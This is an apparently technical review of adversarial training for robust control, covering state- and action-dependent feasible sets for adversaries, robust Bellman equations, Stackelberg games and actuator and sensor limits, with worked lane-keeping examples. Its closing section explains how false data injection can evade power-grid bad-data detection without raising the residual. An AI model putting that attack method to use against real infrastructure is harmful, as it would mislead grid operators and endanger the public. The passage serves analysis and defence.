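# State- and action-dependent feasible sets in adversarial training

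## Adversarial training and the limits placed on the adversary

Adversarial training aims to make a learned controller robust. While the controller learns its task, a second program, the adversary, looks for the disturbances that do the most harm and applies them, so training includes hard cases that would otherwise be rare. Most designers limit the adversary by fixing a maximum disturbance size that applies everywhere. A smaller body of work uses a state- and action-dependent feasible set, meaning that the permitted disturbances depend on the situation the system is in (its state) and on what the controller is doing (its action). The aim is to train the controller only against disturbances that could physically happen.

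### A car that keeps its lane

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to hold or change lanes, and their set-up illustrates most of the terms needed here. The *state* s is the car's position, speed and orientation at one moment. The *action* a is an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s² together with a steering angle between −20° and 20°, chosen every 0.05 seconds. After each step, the program receives a *reward*, a number that is highest within 5 cm of the middle of the target lane and falls as the car drifts away. Leaving the road incurs a 5-point penalty and ends the run. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less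 by a discount factor γ per step. The *policy* π is the rule for choosing actions, here a neural network, and training adjusts it until the expected return stops rising.

A real car has to estimate its position in the lane, and the policy acts on that estimate. Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, built a lane-keeping controller whose input includes the lateral deviation from the lane centre, the heading angle, the forward speed, and a description of the centreline that a separate network extracts from camera images. Such an input, called the *observation*, is close to the true state in clear weather but may not be in snow.

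### Three places to interfere

The *adversary* is an optimizer or a second learned policy that picks disturbances to make the first policy fail. The change it makes at one time step is a *perturbation*, δ. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty control tasks, distinguishes three points at which a perturbation can enter.

An adversary's perturbation can enter at the observation, so that the policy receives s + δ while the car's true state is still s. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car with a GPS error that plans a sound route from the wrong starting point and hits a wall. The perturbation can also enter at the action, so that the policy commands a steering angle α and the wheels turn to α + δ. Finally, it can enter at the dynamics,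 which determine how the world responds. In that case the observation and the command are both intact, but the road has less grip, or the car in the next lane speeds up halfway through a lane change.

These differ in how the harm arises. A false reading matters only if it changes what the policy does, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, point out in their survey. If the policy would have steered the same way regardless, the run continues as though nothing had happened. A change to the dynamics alters the next state directly, and with it everything that follows. (Schott and colleagues count perturbed actions as a change of dynamics for this reason.)

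Wherever δ enters, the training objective has the same form:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\delta_t \in \Delta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

For a fixed policy, the inner minimum is the lowest expected return that perturbations in the permitted set Δ can cause. This is the policy's *worst-case value*, which can be computed step by step with a recursion called the robust Bellman equation. The outer maximum selects the policy with the highest worst-case value. The formula does not include *nominal performance*, the return when nothing interferes, so improving the worst case can lower it.

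*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives separate versions of the objective for observations, actions and dynamics. For the observation version, Zhang and colleagues proved by counterexample that sometimes no policy acting only on the current observation has the best worst-case value in every state, and that a randomized policy can beat every deterministic one. Training may therefore have no optimal policy to converge to, and may have to trade off worst-case value between states.

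### The training loop of 2017

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) turned the max-min objective into a procedure for neural networks that later methods still build on. At every time step, the policy and the adversary both receive the true state and choose their actions simultaneously, so the adversary cannot react to the policy's latest choice. The simulator computes the next state from both actions. The policy receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, which makes this a zero-sum game.

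The updates alternate:

1. Give both networks random starting parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run a batch of episodes, adjust the policy to raise its return, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
3. Hold the policy fixed. Run fresh episodes and adjust the adversary to lower that return, again for a set number of rounds.
4. Go back to step 2.

The adversary has to keep learning because a policy that trains against a fixed opponent can memorize how to counter it. The adversary does not need the same controls as the policy. Pinto and colleagues compare shared controls to a learner and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They prefer to give the adversary more freedom, and in their experiments it pushed on chosen points of a simulated robot, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. Policies trained this way performed better than ordinarily trained ones when the robot's mass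 or the floor's friction changed at test time. They also lost little performance when nothing disturbed them. The best policy for a two-legged walker earned a reward of 5,854, compared with 5,418 for ordinary training, and the best for the hopper earned 3,590, compared with 3,614.

Ma and colleagues had more trouble with the car, where they ran the same loop with an adversary that altered acceleration and steering. They saw three kinds of failure. Some policies became too cautious to drive well. Others failed early in training and never recovered. The adversary also tended to settle on a constant disturbance at full strength, and the policy overfitted to it. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) attributes unstable training of this kind to an adversary that converges faster than the policy it opposes. Alternating training is still used, though. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) applies it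 to a driving policy for unprotected left turns.

### Why there has to be a limit

A policy learns nothing about driving by training against an adversary with unlimited control over the car's lateral reading or steering. If the adversary could set the lateral reading to any value, the reading would carry no information, and the policy could do no better than ignore it. If the adversary could add any angle to the steering, it could cancel every command.

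Zhang and colleagues restrict their adversary because the problem can become trivial without bounds. Schott and colleagues describe how very large feasible sets lead to a policy that gives every action the same probability in every state. Much smaller sets can also hinder training, because reinforcement learning needs runs that contain some reward. Wang and Liu (2025) observe in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* that a policy disabled by an attack may never collect any.

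The usual limit is a *norm ball*. For observations it is the set

$$B_\varepsilon(s) = \{\hat{s} : \lVert \hat{s} - s \rVert_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

which holds every reading ŝ within distance ε of the truth. The subscript p fixes how to measure distance. With p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. With p = ∞, the most common choice in this field, it is the largest change in any single coordinate, so every coordinate may move by up to ε independently of the others. The number ε is the same in every state. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L_∞-Norm Sets*, still describe this as the common way to bound an observation adversary. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for instance, probes the stability of its driving policy with perturbations of at most 0.1. The same idea carries over to actions and forces. Ma and colleagues cap the adversary at 20% of the maximum acceleration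 and steering, which comes to 0.6 m/s² and 4°, and Pinto and colleagues cap the size of the push.

Papers that impose physical constraints on the adversary often compare their results with "unconstrained" training. The term is misleading because the adversary in that training is nearly always still confined to a norm ball, which limits the size of its perturbations but imposes no further physical constraint.

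The choice of bound matters because a learned adversary goes to the edge of its allowed set. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) reports an adversary that tends to operate at its perturbation limits, and explains that nothing in its reward discourages this. Ma and colleagues saw the same behavior and gave their adversary a bonus for staying below the maximum. *Taming the Adversary* divides the damage by the squared size of the disturbance. Both remedies change how large a disturbance the adversary chooses, but they leave impossible disturbances in the set. If the edge of the set consists of impossible disturbances, the policy spends much of its training on them.

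### What a fixed ball gets wrong

A ball with p = ∞ and ε = 0.1 around the car's observation, measured in metres, radians and metres per second, allows errors of very different importance. The lateral reading may be off by 10 cm, which is believable. The speed may be off by 0.1 m/s, which hardly matters. The heading may be off by 0.1 radians, or 5.7°, and a car travelling at 10 m/s with that heading error moves sideways by about a metre every second. Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues raised the same problem of units for the step size of their attack in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, an early attempt at "physically plausible" perturbations.

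Chen and colleagues measured how much the effect of an error depends on which coordinate it changes. They took a trained policy for the simulated hopper, which had a return of about 3,548 without disturbance, and added a constant error to one coordinate of its observation at a time. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle left the return at 3,584, while the same error in the torso's angular velocity cut it to 415. Rescaling each coordinate would even out some of this difference, but not the part that changes from moment to moment, since a robot about to fall is more sensitive than a stable one. These figures measure damage, and a damaging perturbation may still be possible. The ball also fails to capture which perturbations can occur, in two ways.

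A fixed bound on the adversary can allow perturbations that are physically impossible. If a car's steering stops at 20° and the policy commands the full 20°, an adversary permitted to change the angle by 4° can subtract that amount, but no fault in the car can turn the wheels to 24°. The feasible set therefore depends on the action. It also depends on the state, including the current angle of the wheels. Ma and colleagues limited the change in steering to 4.5° per time step to approximate their real test vehicle. If an adversary jumps from +4° to −4° under a steady command, the wheels would have to turn 8° in one step, which exceeds that limit. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) keeps only the part of the perturbation ball that lies inside the state domain. For a car that cannot reverse, this would remove a negative speed reading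 but not the 8° change in steering, because both angles are legal values on their own.

The ball also excludes large perturbations that do happen. When snow covers lane markings, a lane detector that mistakes a tyre track for the edge of the lane could easily be wrong by a metre, ten times the permitted error. There are many more cases with camera images. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an image-generating model to make realistic observations that differ in content from the true scene and fall well outside the usual norm limits. These observations sharply reduce the rewards of the policies under attack. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning* explicitly excludes such attacks from its threat model, so a policy trained that way does not encounter them during training.

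The ball covers the one-metre error only if ε is at least 1, but ε = 1 also allows a heading error of 1 radian (57°) on a straight road. A smaller ε rules out that unrealistic heading error, but also the one-metre error that snow can cause.

### Two meanings of "feasible"

The obvious remedy is to permit only feasible perturbations, but the literature uses that word for two different things.

In one sense, a perturbation is feasible if it can occur. Wang and Liu use the word this way when they rearrange the kitchen in a cooking game before the policy starts, putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter or onions in an empty pot, and require that the new arrangement be reachable from the ordinary starting position. In the other sense, common in control theory and in research on safe reinforcement learning, a situation is feasible if at least one policy can still succeed from it. Mandlekar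 and colleagues touch on this sense when they note that a perturbation can make a controllable system uncontrollable, so that no sequence of inputs brings it to the desired state.

Whether a situation can occur is separate from whether a policy can recover from it. Sheet ice can cover a bend, for example, and a car that meets it at high speed may crash however it steers. The wheels cannot turn to 24°, but a policy could probably correct for that angle easily. A situation may also be solvable even if the current policy fails in it. Wang and Liu used supervised learning to restore basic competence in the rearranged kitchens before training with reinforcement learning. The resulting policies coped far better with arrangements in which ordinary policies had failed.

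From here on, a perturbation is *realizable* if the physical system, or a real attacker acting on it, could produce it. A situation is *solvable* if at least one policy could still succeed in it. The *feasible set* Δ(s,a) contains the perturbations that the adversary may use when the system is in state s and the policy takes action a. It is meant to contain exactly the realizable perturbations. Methods that exclude unsolvable situations apply a different test, because a realizable perturbation can make a situation unsolvable and an unrealizable one can leave it solvable.

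## The feasible set as a function of state and action

A designer usually defines the feasible set Δ(s,a) with inequalities that a perturbation δ has to satisfy. For the lane-keeping car of Ma and colleagues, let φ be the current angle of the wheels and a the steering angle that the policy commands. The adversary's 4° cap, the 20° steering range and the 4.5° limit on turning per time step then combine into

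$$\Delta(s,a)=\{\delta:\ |\delta|\le 4^\circ,\ \ |a+\delta|\le 20^\circ,\ \ |a+\delta-\varphi|\le 4.5^\circ\}$$

If the wheels are at 4° and the policy commands 0°, the adversary can choose any perturbation δ from −0.5° to 4°. If the wheels are at 20° and the policy commands 20°, the range is −4° to 0°. A norm ball would keep only the limit on the size of δ.

The state has to include the wheel angle φ, because the feasible set depends on it. The set can be empty. For example, if the wheels are straight and the policy commands 20°, δ would have to be −15.5° or lower, because the wheels can turn only 4.5° in one step, but the 4° limit on δ forbids this. The designer therefore has to reduce the command to an angle the wheels can reach before the adversary adds δ.

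### The worst case one step at a time

The worst-case value of a policy π under this set satisfies a robust Bellman equation with a minimum inside it:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,a,\delta)}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]\Big]$$

In state s, the policy draws an action a. The adversary looks through Δ(s,a) for the perturbation that gives the lowest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The system then moves to a next state s′ with probabilities P, which depend on all three. (The reward here may depend on s′, since a disturbance often does its harm by changing where the system ends up.) To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, replace the average over actions with a maximum:

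$$V^{*}(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{*}(s')\big]$$

A computer can solve either equation by starting with any guess for V, computing the right-hand side in every state, and repeating with the result as the next guess. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) prove that, with finitely many states and actions, each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce the error to 1% of its starting size. The notes use sets of transition probabilities where this report uses sets of perturbations, but the two are easy to convert. Each δ in Δ(s,a) produces one probability distribution over next states, and together these distributions form the set for that state and action.

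### Rectangularity

The step-by-step calculation assumes *(s,a)-rectangularity*, which means that the adversary's choice at one state and action doesn't restrict its choices at any other. The name comes from geometry, where the two coordinates of a point in a rectangle can vary independently. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, developed robust dynamic programming under this assumption in 2005. A set that depends only on the current s and a is automatically rectangular.

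Many real disturbances are correlated across states. If a road is icy, it is probably icy around the next bend too, but a rectangular adversary can make one state icy and the next dry. Grand-Clément gives an example that shows how much this extra freedom can matter. An unknown probability p affects two states, A and B. In A, the best action earns 1 − p on average. In B, a safe action earns 0 and a gamble earns 2p − 1 on average. A run lasts one step and starts in either state with equal probability. A policy that takes the best action in A and tosses a coin between the two actions in B earns ¼ on average whatever p is, because a change in p that lowers its earnings in one state raises them equally in the other. If the adversary could set p separately in each state, it would choose p = 1 in A and p = 0 in B, and no policy could guarantee more than 0.

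Designers accept this pessimism because the alternative is hard to compute. For general sets, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes this difficulty to the lack of convergent Bellman recursions for non-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément explains more exactly that the recursion can still be written down and still converges, but its limit may not be the worst-case value. The limit is correct for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor only if the set, once all mixtures of its members are added, is *s-rectangular*. This weaker condition requires independence between states but allows links between the actions available in one state. For particular kinds of reward, some other sets also work.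 *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that a recursion still works for "r-rectangular" sets, in which a few independent factors drive all the transitions.

Limits that depend on the adversary's earlier perturbations, such as a cap on total effort, also violate rectangularity unless the state includes a record of those perturbations.

### The order of moves

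A perturbation's feasible set can depend only on what has already happened, so it matters when in the time step the perturbation occurs. In each step, the system is in state s, the sensors deliver an observation, the policy chooses an action a, the motors and outside forces act, and the system reaches state s′. A perturbed action or force comes after the policy's choice, so its feasible set can be Δ(s,a). For example, a steering error can be larger when the car steers harder. A perturbed observation comes before the choice and helps determine it, so its set can depend on s and on earlier actions (a camera may blur after a sharp turn, for example) but not on a.

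Zhang and colleagues define a set of this kind for observations. In their *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, B(s) contains every state that the adversary may report when the true state is s. They describe it as usually a set of neighboring states that suits the task, such as those within a sensor's error. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value satisfies

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,a)}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

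The minimum is now outside the sum over actions, so the adversary must choose one false reading ŝ before the policy samples an action, whereas an adversary that perturbs the action can choose δ after seeing the sampled action.

This difference affects whether a policy gains anything by acting at random. It gains nothing against an adversary that already knows a, and Grand-Clément proves that some deterministic policy is optimal for (s,a)-rectangular sets. Randomness can help if the adversary has to commit before it sees the action. In one of the notes' two-state examples, the best policy picks one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%. In a three-state example with false observations from Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is optimal without interference earns nothing once the adversary swaps the reports of two states and reports the third as one of them. A policy that acts at random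 in every state ignores the reports and still earns some reward.

They also bound the damage that false readings can do. The loss in value is at most a constant α times the largest distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state s and at any reading in B(s). The distance runs from 0 (identical behavior) to 1 (no overlap), and

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|r|$$

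The bound is loose. At γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no two values can differ by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the policy's action probabilities change by less than about 1% across B(s).

Control engineers reached an action-dependent set by another route. Rakovic, Kerrigan and colleagues (2006), in *Reachability analysis of discrete-time systems with disturbances*, study systems of the form x⁺ = f(x,u,w), where x is the state, u the control input and w a disturbance from a set W(x,u). This is Δ(s,a) in other letters. Their problem has no rewards or probabilities. They ask from which states a controller can be certain of reaching a target set X, and for a single step the answer is

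$$\{x:\ \text{some } u \text{ gives } f(x,u,w)\in X \text{ for every } w\in W(x,u)\}$$

The controller picks u first, and every disturbance that this u permits has to lead into the target.

In the training loop of Pinto and colleagues, the policy and the adversary choose simultaneously, so the adversary does not know the policy's action a and cannot ensure that its perturbation lies in Δ(s,a). To use an action-dependent set, a designer has to either give the adversary a as an input or correct its proposed perturbation once a is known.

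### Smaller sets and valid guarantees

If a second feasible set Δ′(s,a) lies inside Δ(s,a) for every state and action, then every policy's worst-case value is at least as high under Δ′ as under Δ. Removing options from a minimum never lowers it, so for any guess V, the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation is at least as large with Δ′ as with Δ. Raising the guess never lowers the result, so the inequality holds after every round of the recursion and for the final values.

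If the same policy has a higher worst-case value after the set shrinks, the test has become easier, and the policy may be no more robust. If the set contains only δ = 0, the worst-case value equals nominal performance. Worst-case returns from two papers are comparable only if both were measured against the same set.

Let D(s,a) be the set of perturbations that really occur. If Δ(s,a) contains D(s,a) at every state and action the policy actually encounters, the policy's real expected return is at least its worst-case value under Δ, because the minimum is taken over a set that includes every real perturbation. If a real perturbation lies outside Δ at such a point, this guarantee no longer holds. The omitted perturbation may be harmless or worse than anything in Δ, and the worst-case value does not show which.

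A set estimated from data may not contain the true model. Grand-Clément leaves as an exercise the proof that the guarantee holds with at least the probability that the set does contain it. This is the probability that the set is right for all states and actions at once. If 100 state-action pairs each had an independent 95% chance of being right, all 100 would be right with a probability of about 0.6%.

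A feasible set that is too large gives a pessimistic estimate. It can also lead training to select a worse action, because the set determines which action training selects.

### A one-dimensional example

A car is one metre from the centre of its lane, so x = 1. The policy applies a correction u between −1 and 1, the car slips by w, and the new position is

$$x' = x + u + w$$

The cost is |x′|, the distance from the centre after one step, which the policy tries to minimize and the adversary to maximize. The road is slippery, and the slip can be larger if the car steers harder: |w| ≤ 0.1 + 1.5|u|. Since 1 + u is never negative, the worst slip always pushes the car in the positive direction, and the worst-case cost of a correction is

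$$J(u) = 1 + u + 0.1 + 1.5|u|$$

For negative u this equals 1.1 + 0.5|u|, so steering towards the centre increases the worst case. The best choice is u = 0, with a worst case of 1.1.

A fixed ball that covers every possible slip needs a radius of 1.6, the largest slip at full steering. Under that ball, the worst case of a correction is 1 + u + 1.6, which is lowest at u = −1.

| Correction u | Largest real slip | Cost without slip | True worst case | Worst case under the ball |
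| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 1.35 | 2.1 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The ball's guarantee is valid, since the worst case under full steering is 1.6. But the ball contains large slips that cannot happen when the car barely steers. These make u = 0 look much worse than it is, so the policy's true worst case is 1.6 when it could have been 1.1.

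Adjusting the radius does not lead to a better action. A ball of any radius ρ adds ρ to the cost of every correction, so u = −1 always has the lowest calculated cost. A controller that ignores slip would choose the same action. With ρ = 0.1, the designer also gets a false guarantee, because the calculated upper bound on the cost is 0.1 but the car can end up 1.6 metres from the centre.

The two sets lead to different choices in this example because slip grows by 1.5 per unit of steering, faster than the benefit of steering. If slip grew by only 0.5 per unit, the worst case for negative u would be 1.1 − 0.5|u|, and full correction would be best under both sets. If there is no slip, the cautious choice of not steering leaves the car a metre off centre, while full steering would bring it exactly to the middle.

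### When the action changes the adversary's options

When the feasible set is Δ(s,a), the policy's action both moves the system and determines what the adversary can do next. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to an action and a follower then responds. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) analyzes the one-step version in which the leader's action restricts the follower's options. *Convex-Concave Zero-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald, 2024) extends the analysis to games with many steps, where the follower chooses from a set C(s,a) that corresponds to Δ(s,a).

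The order of moves does not affect the result of a zero-sum game if each side has its own fixed, convex set of options and the cost is convex in one side's choice and concave in the other's (von Neumann's minimax theorem). Goktas and Greenwald show that the order can matter when one side's options depend on the other's choice. In their example, the leader picks x and the follower picks y, both between −1 and 1 and subject to x + y ≤ 0. The leader wants to minimize x² + y + 1 and the follower wants to maximize it. If the leader goes first, the follower answers with y = −x, so the cost is x² − x + 1 and the leader's best choice is x = ½, at a cost of ¾. If the follower goes first, it can choose y = 1, which leaves x = −1 as the leader's only option, and the cost is 3.

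The direction of the change is odd, because seeing the opponent's move first is normally an advantage. Here, whichever side moves second has to make the constraint hold. In the slipping car example, if the adversary could commit to a slip of 1.6 in advance, the policy would have to steer at full strength to make that slip possible, at a cost of 1.6 instead of 1.1. This reversed order makes no physical sense, because a patch of ice can't force a driver to steer.

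The two orders of play give the same value again if the adversary commits to a rule that sets a slip for every possible correction. Its best rule is w = 0.1 + 1.5|u|. The best correction against this rule is u = 0, with a loss of 1.1, the same as when the policy moves first. Grand-Clément proves the general result for finitely many states and actions. If the sets are (s,a)-rectangular, the two orders give the same value when the adversary chooses a response for every state and action, even if the sets are not convex.

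The result therefore depends on which solution a training method searches for. A common target is an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve by changing its own choice alone. When the options depend on each other, such a pair is called a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, and the car has just one, u = −1 with w = 1.6. If the slip stays at 1.6, a gentler correction would break the constraint, so the policy has no better permitted move. This equilibrium has the same bad action that the ball produced. As Goktas and colleagues point out, a generalized Nash equilibrium is never better for the leader than the Stackelberg solution. In their experiments on reach-avoid problems, in which an agent has to reach a goal and avoid danger, the Stackelberg policies did better than the Nash policies at both.

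Gradients can go wrong in the same way. A gradient method improves the policy by small steps in the direction that lowers the cost. With a fixed feasible set, it can hold the adversary's best response still while it works out that direction. If the set moves with the action, this leaves something out. Let f(x,y) be the cost, y* the follower's best response, and g_k(x,y) ≥ 0 the constraints on the follower. Goktas and Greenwald show that, where the worst-case cost V(x) has a gradient, it is

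$$\nabla V(x)=\nabla_x f(x,y^*)+\sum_k \lambda_k\,\nabla_x g_k(x,y^*)$$

The multiplier λ_k measures how much the worst-case cost would rise if constraint k became slightly looser. It is zero if the constraint is not limiting the adversary. If every combination of moves satisfies the constraints, the game is an ordinary min-max game, as *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2022) notes.

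For the car, take any u between −1 and 0. With w held fixed, the cost changes by +1 per unit of u, so a gradient method lowers u until it reaches −1. The constraint 0.1 + 1.5|u| − w ≥ 0 has a multiplier of 1 and adds −1.5 to the gradient. The true gradient is therefore −0.5, and with this gradient the method raises u to 0. In the example from Goktas and Greenwald, the uncorrected method with a step size of 1 alternates between x and −x. Its average is 0, where the worst-case cost is 1. The corrected method, started at ⅛, alternates between ⅛ and ⅞ and averages ½, which is the right answer.

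In reinforcement learning, a method omits the extra term from its gradient estimate if it differentiates the cost with respect to the action while holding a recorded perturbation fixed. Methods that compare the returns of sampled actions include the term, provided the adversary chooses a new perturbation for each action, because those returns already reflect the action's effect on the feasible set.

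A best action may not exist if the feasible set jumps. Suppose that the slip is at most 0.1 for corrections smaller than 0.5 in magnitude, but can reach 1.6 at 0.5 and above, where the tyres lose their grip. As the correction approaches −0.5, the worst case approaches 0.6, but at −0.5 it is 2.1. For this reason, Goktas and Greenwald require the set to change continuously with the leader's move and never to be empty. Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald (2022), in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, prove that games with many steps then have a solution in which each side's choice depends only on the current state, and that repeated use of a Bellman equation finds it. For gradient methods, the known guarantees also need the worst-case cost to be a convex function of the leader's choice, and without that condition the problem is NP-hard. Adversarial training usually produces neural-network policies,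 whose worst-case cost is generally not convex in the network's parameters, so these guarantees do not extend to them.

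## Deriving the set from physical limits and laws

The limits of the actuators, the motors and valves that carry out the policy's commands, are the easiest constraints to write down because a data sheet usually lists them. Physical laws that relate several quantities can exclude far more perturbations, but they are harder to express, and the sets they define are harder to search.

### Actuators

Take an actuator that can deliver any output between −1 and 1, and an adversary that can add an offset of up to 0.3 in either direction. If the policy commands 0, the adversary can use the whole interval from −0.3 to 0.3. If the policy commands 0.8, an offset of 0.3 would need an output of 1.1, so δ can only lie between −0.3 and 0.2. For an output limit u and a maximum offset ρ, the feasible set is

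$$\Delta(a)=\big[\max(-\rho,\,-u-a),\ \min(\rho,\,u-a)\big]$$

Engineers call this effect *saturation*, and it also limits the car's steering. It applies to errors that arise before or inside the actuator, such as those from a badly calibrated amplifier. A gust of wind acts on the machine directly and can add its full force even when the motor is at its limit, so the designer has to know where the disturbance enters.

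Some recent methods do not account for saturation. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ℓ∞ ball whether the policy commands zero or full output. Its adversary, like that of Pinto and colleagues, chooses δ without observing the action.

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, keep the executed action valid by mixing. In their *noisy-action* model, the adversary picks an action b from the same range as the policy, and the system executes

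$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,b$$

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The perturbation is therefore δ = α(b − a). With a = 0.8, α = 0.1 and b anywhere in [−1, 1], δ lies between −0.18 and 0.02. The mixture is always a legal action if the action set is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members.

In the noisy-action model with α = 0.1, the executed action equals 0.9a plus a number between −0.1 and 0.1. The feasible set is therefore a ball of fixed size centered on the command scaled down by 10%. This suits a motor that has lost torque, but not one with the correct strength and a drifting zero point.

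In the *probabilistic-action* model of the same paper, the adversary replaces the action completely, but only with probability α at each step. Tessler and colleagues liken this to a sudden push, and the noisy-action model to a steady force such as extra weight. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) models gain errors from worn or mismatched actuators by multiplying the action by factors that stay constant for a whole episode. The paper lists saturation and delays among the effects its method does not cover.

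The following table gives the permitted δ for three commands to an actuator with limits of −1 and 1.

| Model of the disturbance | a = 0 | a = 0.8 | a = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed ball, ±0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Offset of ±0.3 with saturation | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.2 | −0.3 to 0 |
| Noisy action, α = 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.18 to 0.02 | −0.2 to 0 |
| Probabilistic action, when the adversary takes over | −1 to 1 | −1.8 to 0.2 | −2 to 0 |
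| Gain error of up to 20%, with saturation | 0 | −0.16 to 0.16 | −0.2 to 0 |

Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is optimal in the probabilistic-action model, while the noisy-action model can require a random one. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return after action a in state s. In the probabilistic model, the expected return is (1−α)Q(s,a) + αQ(s,b), where b is the adversary's action, so the best b doesn't depend on a. In the noisy model, the expected return is Q(s,(1−α)a + αb), so the best b can depend on a. Because the adversary can't see a, choosing it at random can help the policy.

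Tessler and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots under both models and tested them on robots of different mass. In most tasks, both policies did better than ordinarily trained ones, even without any disturbance. On an inverted pendulum, the probabilistic model did worse than ordinary training, possibly because a strong adversary makes it impossible to balance the pole. They consider it an advantage that the designer has to supply only α, or a function α(s) if the strength should vary with the state. The mixture is always a legal command, but its size is not tied to the errors a real motor makes, because they chose α = 0.1 after trying five values on the hopper instead of measuring an actuator.

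### Sensors

A sensor has a range and a resolution, and an attacker can reach some sensors but not others. If z is the list of true readings, q the smallest step that a sensor can report, and C the set of sensors within the adversary's reach, then

$$\Delta(s)=\{\delta:\ z_{\min}\le z+\delta\le z_{\max},\ \ z+\delta \text{ is a multiple of } q,\ \ \delta_i=0 \text{ for } i\notin C\}$$

Suppose a speed sensor reports values from 0 to 60 m/s in steps of 0.1. At a true speed of 20 m/s, a norm ball of radius 0.05 contains no reading except 20.0, so an adversary confined to it cannot change the reading. The sensor's range and resolution limit an attacker who tampers with the sensor itself, but one who rewrites its messages on the way to the controller can send any number that the message format allows and the controller accepts.

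The set C of sensors that can be perturbed often matters more than the range of the perturbation. When snow disturbs a car, C includes the camera but probably not the wheel-speed sensor. Access can also limit C when the disturbance is a deliberate attack. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) points out that a power-grid meter inside a guarded substation is much harder to reach than one in a locked box outside a building.

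### Readings that have to agree

Power grids have more meters than they need, and the laws of electricity connect their readings. For example, at a junction where the current through meter 1 splits between meters 2 and 3, the three meters might show 10, 6 and 4 amperes. If an attacker raises only the first reading to 11, the readings visibly contradict each other, but they stay consistent if the attacker also raises the second to 7.

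Grid operators look for such contradictions through *state estimation*. Let x be the n unknown quantities that describe the grid, z the m meter readings and e the measurement errors. In the linear approximation known as the DC model,

$$z=Hx+e$$

where the matrix H follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre computes the x̂ that fits the readings best and then the *residual* ‖z − Hx̂‖, which measures how badly the best fit still disagrees with the meters. If the residual exceeds a threshold τ, the control centre concludes that some reading is bad.

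Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can pass this test by adding Hc to the readings, for any vector c. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes

$$\lVert z+Hc-H(\hat{x}+c)\rVert=\lVert z-H\hat{x}\rVert$$

which is what it was before. The error c can be as large as the attacker likes. Any other change has a part that no choice of c can produce, and that part affects the residual. In the junction example, x is the pair of branch currents. Adding 1 ampere to meters 1 and 2 is Hc with c = (1, 0), while adding 1 ampere to meter 1 alone produces a residual of about 0.58.

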